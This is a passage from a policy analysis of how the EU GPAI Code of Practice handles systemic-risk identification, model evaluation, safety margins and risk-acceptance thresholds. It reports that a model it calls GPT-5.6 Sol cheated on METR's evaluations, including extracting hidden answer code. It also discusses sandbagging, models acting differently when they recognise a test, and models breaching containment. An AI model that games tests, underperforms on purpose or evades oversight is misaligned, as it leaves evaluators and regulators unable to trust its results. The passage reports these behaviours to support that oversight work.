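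European Partnership for Democracy, a civil-society organisation, makes a narrower complaint in its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025). It objects that the Code mentions risks to democracy only under harmful manipulation and in language too abstract to act on, and it wants the Code to name concrete threats such as vote suppression. The first objection is mistaken, because Appendix 1.1 also lists democratic processes among its examples. But a provider can consider those examples and then reject them, so the request for more concrete threats in the fixed list still has some merit.

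The main defence of the fixed list is that Article 3(65) of the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a voluntary code can't remove that condition. The Code's chairs wanted enforcement limited to such risks. According to the appendix, the four risks also take account of international approaches, as the Act requires.

Defenders can add that other laws deal with discrimination. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools. How an employer uses a tool also often matters as much as the model inside it. But the duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027, and each employer sees only its own results, while the model's provider could detect a bias that affects all of them.

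The defenders have the better legal argument, because much of what Hacker and colleagues want would require changing the Act. But the critics are right that, in practice, a company decides whether to take on more work on fundamental rights. They overstate the contrast if they describe the fixed list as covering only catastrophic misuse. The list also includes loss of control, which doesn't require a malicious user, and harmful manipulation, whose definition mentions democratic processes and fundamental rights.

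The scientific panel could narrow the gap. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel met on 23 November 2026 to discuss the scope of its first work on evaluations and on all four fixed risks. It grouped harmful manipulation with "socio-technical risks", a phrase broad enough to include discrimination. If the panel publishes findings on discrimination, Signatories will have to consider them when compiling their lists.

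### Writing the scenarios

Once a Signatory has its list of systemic risks, Measure 2.2 requires it to write "appropriate" scenarios in which each risk might occur. The Signatory chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them.

The provider must build on these scenarios when it models a risk, which means tracing the paths that could lead from the model to the harm. It then uses this work to estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. Leaving out a scenario has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a harm could happen in three ways, no two of which can happen together, with probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%. The total is 7%, but a provider that overlooks the third will estimate 3%. It may also fail to run the test that would have revealed the danger, or to build a safeguard against it.

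A scenario also needs enough detail to show where the model would make a difference. "A terrorist uses the model to make a biological weapon" is too vague for that. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) uses a chain of seven steps that begins with the intention to attack and ends with the release of the pathogen. In between, the attacker has to develop an idea, design and test the agent, and turn it into a weapon.

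A model can increase the danger without making any single step easy. If four of the steps each have a 50% chance of success, an attacker has about a 6% chance of completing all four. Raising each step's chance to 60% more than doubles the overall chance, to about 13%. A provider that examined each step alone might dismiss each improvement as small.

Providers can also overlook the setting in which people use a model. GovAI finds that biological evaluations have concentrated on the standard public release and paid less consistent attention to other settings, such as trusted access programmes for selected users. Similarly, if all of a provider's loss-of-control scenarios begin after release, they leave out a model that escapes from its test environment. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models breached containment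 and what they changed in their risk assessments afterwards.

The Code gives providers some chances to find what they missed. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and they must monitor the model after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the fourth meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about real-world use could support risk assessment and complement the tests done before release. Such information can reveal a scenario the provider missed, but only after people have started using the model.

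### ESM3, a model that may never enter the process

These steps apply only if the model counts as a general-purpose model with systemic risk under the AI Act. ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, may not count as one, even though biological weapons are on the fixed list. A user supplies part of the information about a protein's sequence, structure and function, such as a sequence fragment or keywords describing what the protein should do, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design new proteins and compare thousands of variants by computer before making any in a laboratory.

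Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The larger versions are available only through its developer's own service, which applies a safety filter to requests. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their judgement about the four steps is subjective, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger.

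It is unclear whether ESM3 counts as a "general-purpose" model under the Act. Recital 98 suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general, and even the smallest ESM3 model is big enough. But the Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language as a criterion, and ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give a model trained specifically for physical systems as an example of one that falls outside the rules.

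The smallest version probably also fails the guidelines' computation test, because its training likely used fewer than 10^23 operations. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 for it, but that figure probably belongs to a larger version. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of training data. With 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens that they report, the smallest version would have needed only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations.

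The Commission can designate a model that falls below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, and Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. But it can designate only general-purpose models, so it would still have to decide whether the model is general-purpose. The guidelines aren't binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. On the Commission's present reading, ESM3's provider has no duty under Article 55 to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

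ESM3 could still appear in another company's assessment. Qureshi and colleagues warn that a language model without working safeguards could give a novice much of the knowledge needed to use a tool like ESM3. The Code lists access to other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk, so a Signatory whose chatbot can operate protein-design software has good reason to write a scenario in which an attacker uses the two together. However, no Signatory has to write a scenario in which an expert downloads ESM3 and uses it without a chatbot.

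## Choosing the tests and estimating the risk

Once a provider has written its scenarios, Commitment 3 of the Code requires it to work out how likely and how severe each harm would be. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, this work has four parts, apart from monitoring after release. The provider gathers information that doesn't depend on its model, tests the model, traces the routes from the model to the harm, and estimates the risk. It can move back and forth between these parts, for example by designing a new test after reading about a new kind of attack.

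The Code is fairly strict about the quality of this work but leaves most of its content open:

| Part of the analysis | What the Code fixes | What the provider chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | The provider must gather some for every systemic risk | The sources, and how widely and deeply to search |
| Model evaluations | At least state-of-the-art, valid and reproducible, with some open-ended testing | The tests, the tasks and the scoring |
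| Elicitation | At least as good as the relevant attackers could manage | The techniques, and how far to go beyond that minimum |
| Tests of safeguards | They must include attempts to defeat the safeguards | Breadth and depth, depending on how much the final decision relies on the safeguards |
| Risk modelling | A state-of-the-art method that builds on the scenarios | The method and the routes to harm |
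| Risk estimate | Probability and severity, from a state-of-the-art method | The format, in numbers or in words |

These requirements apply to the full assessment that a provider must complete before release. The lighter checks it runs during development do not have to meet Appendix 3's standards for evaluations.

### From information to an estimate

The outside information can come from literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, studies of competitors' models, or interviews with experts and with people the model might affect. The provider has to use it when designing its tests, because scores are hard to interpret without context. For example, if a model answers 60% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, whether that is alarming depends on how well experts do on the same questions, and on whether would-be attackers usually fail for lack of knowledge or for lack of laboratory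 skill.

Risk modelling uses the test score to estimate harm. Suppose 50 criminal groups try to shut down a hospital network each year, each has a 2% chance of success without the AI model, and a successful attack costs €10 million. On average, one attack a year succeeds. If the AI model raises each group's chance to 3%, the average rises to 1.5 and expected damage rises by €5 million a year. If it raises the chance to 6%, expected damage rises by €20 million a year. A trial with a few dozen participants could easily fail to distinguish 3% from 6%, so the estimate should be a range. The number of groups and the cost of an attack are also uncertain.

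The Code doesn't require a calculation like this, and there is a reasonable case for giving the estimate in words. Nobody has data on how often AI-assisted pandemics occur, and a figure such as 0.3% can look more certain than it is. But words also hide assumptions. In the hospital example, a provider could call both €5 million and €20 million "moderate", and a reader would not notice if a later test quadrupled the estimate. A provider that prefers words could at least state the range of probability and damage each word covers, as some intelligence agencies do for the probability of terms such as "likely".

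### What a good test requires

Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary divides into three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result is as accurate as possible within the test itself. A provider can show this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the model did not see the questions in training.
- External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The provider can document how the test environment differs from the real world.
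- Reproducibility means that someone else who uses the same data, code and conditions gets a consistent result.

These aims can conflict, because if a provider publishes its questions so that others can repeat the test, the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which can then score well from memory. To avoid this, the Code lets the provider share the material securely with the AI Office.

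A model can also fail a test because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little computing time or no access to a web browser. The rules on elicitation in Appendix 3.2 therefore require testers to match what the attackers in the scenario could do. If a well-funded group could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, the testers have to try that too. They must also give the model the kinds of tools it is expected to have when in use. But since the provider writes the scenarios, it partly decides how much testing the rules require. If its scenarios involve only amateurs, its testers have less to match than if they also involve professional hackers.

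Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed list of questions tests only for what its author thought of. Under Appendix 3.4, the testers need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years of work in the field, and enough computation for long and repeated runs. They also need engineering support to find bugs that would make the model seem less capable than it is. Where appropriate, the provider must give them the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. None of these rules specifies a particular test or scoring method.

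### One model, three results

The scoring rule alone can greatly change a result. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published three estimates, all from the same evaluation, of how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. They ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 (METR, 2026).

The measure is the 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

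p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with an 11-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for 11 hours. When it finishes a task, it is usually much faster than a person.

Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software, and had to decide how to count it:

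| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which it solves six properly, cheats on eight and fails six. Its success rate is 30% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success. Judged on these tasks alone, its horizon is below 16 hours in the first case, exactly 16 hours in the second and above 16 hours in the third.

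METR considers none of its three estimates robust. The highest is far above the range that its tasks can measure reliably, which ends at about 16 hours. After METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, so rescoring a few of them can move the top of the curve a long way. Discarding the attempts with cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The lowest estimate assumes that METR caught the cheating and that an attempt with cheating shows no ability to do the task honestly. METR also believes that the wording of its instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

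The choice between these numbers would matter to a regulator. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do legitimate software work. It makes less sense for cyber offence, because breaking into a hidden test suite is evidence of the skill being assessed. A provider assessing that risk should report such exploits as separate findings.

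METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on the time horizon. More time would not have settled the scoring question. An evaluation like this typically takes METR at least one to two weeks, which fits within the 20 business days that are appropriate for most methods under the Code.

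The June figures come from METR's older tasks. METR's November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

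### What public benchmarks cover

Instead of designing its own tests, a provider could use public benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run on any model. A month after the final version of the Code appeared, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined in *Bench-2-CoP* how well popular benchmarks match it. They chose five benchmarks from the public documents of five large developers, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, which brought the total to 194,955 questions.

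The researchers then matched each question to the capabilities and propensities that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. They used 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than the final Code, because they left out the capability to infringe fundamental rights and merged two kinds of misalignment. Experts first labelled 597 questions by hand. The researchers compared three language models' answers with these labels and used the most accurate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

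Of the 22 categories, 17 had at least one question, but the questions were spread extremely unevenly. A question could count towards more than one category.

| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | Over 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Lack of reliability | About 36,000 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
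| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Power-seeking and resistance to changed goals | 15 |
| Self-reasoning | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI models | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI models | 0 |

Even the large totals overstate how much the questions test these risks. Most of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, where the researchers counted a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They also calculated that 88% of all the questions bear on harmful manipulation, but only by including those on hallucination and bias. Only 642 questions test a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

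However, the choice of benchmarks probably exaggerates the gap. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, confidential evaluations, and SecureBio, a biosecurity test that their survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their study therefore doesn't show that developers failed to test for dangerous capabilities, but it does establish that a provider could not meet Commitment 3 by reporting only its scores on the most popular benchmarks, because a model's answers to all 194,955 questions would not show whether it can evade human oversight.

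Newer public tools are aimed more directly at the Code's four specified risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, presented one in September, called the Systemic Risk Index. It takes 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorts them by risk, and runs them on 18 models in three stages:

1. The model answers the original item. This result serves only for comparison, because the model may have seen the item in training.
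2. The model answers altered versions, for example in different words or a more casual tone. In one version, it gets a second chance to reconsider its answer.
3. The model meets the same request in a simulated workplace, with instructions, documents and pressure to finish a task.

Each response gets a score, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. Users can view either the average or the worst case, which counts only the lowest score for each item in the second and third stages. The models' worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than their averages. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B both average about 72, but Gemma's worst-case score is 50 and Llama's is 36. A provider that reported only averages would make the two look equally safe.

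Users can also decide how much a model's general capability should count against it. The final score is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight on capability. Suppose a capable model has s = 80 and c = 50, and a weak one has s = 60 and c = 20. At w = 0, the capable model leads by 80 to 60. At w = 0.5, the weak model leads by about 69 to 63, because it could do less damage if it misbehaved. Neither weight is wrong, but a provider that chose one without disclosing it would be deciding the ranking for users.

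The index is easier to check than most provider reports because its code, data and results are public. Its weakest area is harmful manipulation. A human rater compared 96 altered items with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of the manipulation items did. Emmerson and colleagues describe the coverage as uneven and do not present the index as a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. They also did not repeat the mapping in *Bench-2-CoP*, so their results don't show how many of its 22 categories public tests now cover.

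### When a model recognises the test

Test results are useful only if a model behaves in much the same way outside the test. A model that recognises a test might behave differently. It could underperform when testers look for dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or refuse harmful requests that it would otherwise accept. This needn't involve a plan, since the model could have learned in training to behave better when given certain kinds of prompt.

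Suppose a model would help with 10% of harmful requests in ordinary use, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and refuses all of those requests. Testers will see it help with only 2% of harmful requests. Running ten times as many tests will make their estimate more precise, but it will still be around 2% instead of 10%.

In its June evaluation, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment, but did not report how often this happened. The Systemic Risk Index measures this indirectly, because its simulated workplaces are partly meant to make a test harder to recognise. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 72 on the original plain questions but only 52 in the simulations, so its answers to the questions poorly predicted its behaviour in a more realistic setting. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 86 to 91. These differences can't be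 attributed to recognition alone, because the simulations also add pressure and a plausible reason for the request. A model may also recognise a simulation as a test.

The Code addresses this problem by requiring, in Appendix 3.2, state-of-the-art techniques to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Appendix 3.4 includes access to the model's written reasoning where appropriate. But a clean result from a model that is good at recognising tests is still weak evidence of safety, and METR doubts that testing before release is enough. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide them, and ruling that out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

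### Whether "state of the art" can bind

Experts disagree about which evaluations count as state-of-the-art. In November the technology writer Ramez Naam used data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of the research tasks AI can complete in practice. METR accepts part of this criticism. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and has found that models do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. In January METR (2026) also reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight. If that ratio held for Sol, its 11.3-hour horizon would fall to roughly 7 to 17 minutes.

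A sceptic could argue that a provider will nearly always find a respected expert to support its choice of method. If several methods compete at the forefront of research, the term "state of the art" doesn't determine which one a provider should use. A provider that wanted a low figure for Sol could report 11.3 hours and truthfully say it had followed the standard method of a leading evaluator. To object, the AI Office would have to show that this method was behind the forefront, not just that it preferred another.

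Experts who disagree about the best method often agree about which methods are bad. For example, nobody in the dispute over time horizons proposes using exam questions to test whether a model can copy itself. Other areas of law use similar standards. English courts generally accept a doctor's decision if a responsible body of medical opinion supports it, but they can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. Similarly, the Code doesn't let a provider defend a weak test by showing that its competitors use it. The minimum standard also rises over time, because a material improvement in evaluation methods can oblige a Signatory to update its Model Report.

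A "state of the art" requirement can rule out poor methods, but it doesn't settle which good method to use, and for Sol that leaves estimates from 11 to 270 hours. The requirement of internal validity narrows the problem, because one way to show validity is to vary the test conditions and check whether the result holds. METR did something similar by publishing all three estimates, which took almost no extra work once the runs were finished. A provider that reported only the lowest would omit the most important finding, which is how much the estimate depends on the scoring. The AI Office could reasonably treat that omission as falling short of the state of the art and expect the provider to allow for the full range in its safety margin.

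## Deciding what level of risk is acceptable

After estimating a risk, a provider must decide whether to accept it. Commitment 4 of the Code (Future of Life Institute edition) gives providers more discretion over this decision than over any other in the process. The legal scholar Gil Gasiola (2025) writes in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that providers judge their risks by their "own pre-determined acceptance criteria".

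### How a provider writes its own test

The provider sets out its criteria in its Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk across all its models. Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code divide the work into five steps:

1. For each systemic risk, the provider defines systemic risk tiers, which are levels of capability such as "can break into a company network without help".
2. It describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk from the model, is acceptable.
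3. It justifies why deciding in this way keeps the risks acceptable.
4. It compares the model with the tiers, adding a safety margin for error and change.
5. It proceeds with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

If the risks are unacceptable, or the provider can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it proceeds. So a model that reaches a tier can still go on sale. The Framework has to describe in general terms which safeguards each tier requires, but the Code doesn't require any tier at which the provider must stop for good.

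The Code requires providers to define measurable tiers in terms of the model's capabilities, though they can add other measures such as risk estimates. They must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. Providers must set tiers for all four systemic risks that the Code specifies, but for other risks, such as discrimination, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

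These limits rule out a promise to stop "if the model becomes dangerous", which isn't measurable, and they require a provider whose model has passed its top tier to define a higher one. But a provider could meet both conditions by setting an absurdly high tier, such as one reached only when a model can break into every bank in Europe in one day. Only the requirement that tiers be "appropriate" and the duty to justify them prevent this.

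A capability tier also differs from a level of risk, because it describes what a model can do, not how many successful attacks its provider would tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends that a framework define the maximum risk the provider will accept. The Code requires the provider to explain how its tiers relate to the risk it accepts, but doesn't require a figure. The provider must also judge the overall risk, and the Code gives no method for doing so. A provider could accept a 1% yearly chance of each of four independent harms without noticing that the chance of at least one is almost 4%.

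The criteria may not be very "pre-determined" either. In established risk management, an organisation sets its criteria while planning, before it identifies and analyses the risks (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Under the Code, a provider must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before release. By then it may already have most of its test results. It can also revise the Framework later, but it must record what it changed and why, and show the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office could compare the dates of these changes with the dates of the tests to see whether the provider raised a tier just after a model came close to it.

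### How the safety margin can decide the outcome

Take an invented provider that sets its cyber tier at 50% on a set of hacking tasks. Its new model solves 38% of them. Whether it can release the model without extra safeguards depends on the margin it chooses:

| | 15-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 38% | 38% |
| Score plus margin | 53% | 43% |
| Tier | 50% | 50% |
| Result | The provider treats the tier as reached and can't release the model without safeguards | The provider treats the tier as not reached and can release the model |

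Adding a margin to the score has the same effect as lowering the tier. In this example, the real limit is 35% with the larger margin and 45% with the smaller one. A provider could set the tier at 60% with a generous-looking margin of 15 points, and its real limit would still be 45%. Reviewers should therefore look at the tier and the margin together.

The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk and to allow for three kinds of problem. The model may change after the assessment, for instance by becoming more capable. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. Safeguards may also fail. In its Model Report, the provider must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the margins it used. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

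To defend the 15-point margin, the provider could write that outside testers got six points more out of its previous model than its own staff did, that new tools added another five points after release, and that it has allowed four points for chance. It would still have to explain why 15 points are enough. If it then added safeguards to release the model, it would also need to allow for people getting around them.

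The 5-point margin is harder to defend. The provider would need evidence that its testers had come close to the model's limit, such as a second team gaining only one point with much more computation. It would also have to commit to reassessing the model before giving it better tools or further training.

A 5-point margin would also need a large test. If the test has 100 tasks and the model solves 38, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 48%, so the margin doesn't cover chance error. With 400 tasks, chance accounts for nearly five points either way, which uses up almost all of the margin. With 1,000 tasks, it accounts for about three, leaving two points for all other sources of error. A provider that chose the 5-point margin based on 100 tasks could not justify it well if the AI Office asked.

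Even a well-calculated margin covers only the errors the provider has thought of. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR scored cheating, and a margin of a few points would not have covered that difference. A provider in this position has to justify the scoring rule before the margin.

### The thresholds companies use

The largest developers had their own frameworks before the Code existed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks vary in how they define tiers, how often the company tests and how large a buffer it leaves below each threshold. They also vary in what the company promises to do in the worst case, from pausing development to deleting the model.

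In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber thresholds of three companies:

| Company and version | What reaches the threshold | What the company compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Not specified |
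| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not specified |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | The model helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No cyber threshold | Not applicable |

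OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, and Google DeepMind's depends on the harm that would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's "High" level but not Google DeepMind's threshold, for instance if good defences meant extra attacks did little damage. Anterola and colleagues think these two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, so the companies could plausibly agree on a common version. They found no equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level at the other two companies.

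Anthropic's previous policy named cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The February version dropped the category, though Anthropic still tests for cyber capabilities. Anthropic has signed the Code, and cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks, so the Framework it gives the AI Office needs a measurable cyber tier. That Framework can be a separate document from Anthropic's published policy.

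The other companies' thresholds may not be measurable as they stand, because "reasonably hardened" targets and harm at "severe scale" leave a lot to interpretation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a more exact tier, which a model reaches when it has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR offers this only as an illustration and warns that the safeguards it lists for the tier may not be sufficient. An outsider with the same set of challenges could check whether a model had reached the tier. But companies often use private tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so the AI Office would need to see those tests to know what a threshold means in practice.

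At all three companies, insiders decide what level of risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides and a committee of the board oversees the process. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The Code allows this. A provider's Framework must describe whether and how input from governments or other outsiders influences the decision, but the provider can comply by truthfully writing that it does not.

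### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber risk is "Critical". On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach that level, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to do so. Two days later it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests.

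This sequence is compatible with the Code, which lets a provider release a model that has reached a tier if the provider adds safeguards and then finds the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI deserves some credit for applying its most serious label to a product it wanted to sell. But OpenAI also wrote the definition of "Critical", decided that Astra met it and decided which restrictions made the release acceptable. If OpenAI uses the same levels in its Framework under the Code, it also needs a new cyber tier above "Critical", because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached.

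The case for a restricted release depends on how much the restrictions reduce harm. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public connection. Limiting access to vetted users brings it below 1, while letting anyone download the model can push it above 1, because people can then remove the safeguards. Suppose a model would add $800 million of cyber damage a year through a public connection. The damage would be $240 million with a multiplier of 0.3 for vetted access, and $1.6 billion with a multiplier of 2 for open downloads.

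These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Anterola and colleagues write that their evidence is weakest on how well different release conditions work, and they treat their own multipliers as assumptions. A provider that defends a release by pointing to restricted access is therefore relying on the number with the least evidence. Its safety margin should account for uncertainty about that number as well as about the test score.

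### Forecasting the next tier

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Seven months later it had a model at "Critical". To prepare providers for such jumps, the Code requires them to estimate in their Frameworks, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

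The provider can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts it makes with other companies. It must give its reasons, including its assumptions and uncertainties, and make its best efforts to collect relevant information from models already on the market.

Suppose the best score of the provider in the invented example rose from 20% to 38% in six months, or three points a month. If the trend continued, a model would reach the 50% tier in four months. The 5-point margin lowers the real limit to 45%, which a model would reach in a little over two months. The provider could reasonably foresee that the risk would soon be unacceptable without safeguards, so it would have to take measures now. The Code doesn't define "soon", and a provider that forecast slower progress could delay those measures.

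There is no stated penalty for a bad forecast, but the AI Office can later check it against the date the provider reached the tier, which it can't do with a claim that a risk is acceptable. The safety margin must take account of how accurate similar assessments have been, so a provider that repeatedly reaches tiers earlier than it forecast should find it harder to defend a small margin. Forecasts also need frequent updates, since OpenAI went from "High" to "Critical" in little more than six months. The Code requires a routine assessment of the Framework every 12 months, or earlier if there are grounds for one.

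### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

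The reasoning is that one company can't make AI safe by itself. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", in a passage Anterola and colleagues quote, because the overall risk depends on several developers. Google DeepMind similarly expects its own framework to protect society only if other organisations adopt comparable measures. A company with a long lead can pause and stay ahead, but if a company level with its rivals pauses, it may do little except let a less careful one overtake it.

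The argument is serious, but it makes the promise weakest when competition is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. It also doesn't change Anthropic's position as a Signatory. Under Measure 4.2, a Signatory can proceed with developing or releasing a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, with no exception for a company without a lead. Anthropic could still argue that its rivals' conduct should affect what counts as acceptable.

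### Marginal-risk clauses

Some frameworks contain a marginal-risk clause, which lets a provider relax its safeguards because other developers' models already pose comparable risk. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

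The argument for these clauses is that safeguards have drawbacks, so they should bring some benefit in return. If anyone can download a model that answers a dangerous question about viruses, a second company that makes its model refuse the same question protects few people and makes the model less useful to medical researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that anyone can download, and concludes that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities. The Code applies a narrow version of this idea by exempting a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for download.

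However, the same paper notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what already exists. A provider that claims its model adds little risk would often not have measured how much it adds. Comparing against a competitor's model is also difficult, because the provider can't see most of the competitor's safeguards or test results.

A further objection is that the clauses could let risk ratchet up. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI, and ten companies release models one after another, each adding 0.2 percentage points. Each company compares its model with the risk that already exists, sees a small increase and goes ahead. After ten releases the chance is 3%, though nobody decided that tripling the risk was acceptable. Two companies could also each cite the other to justify weaker safeguards.

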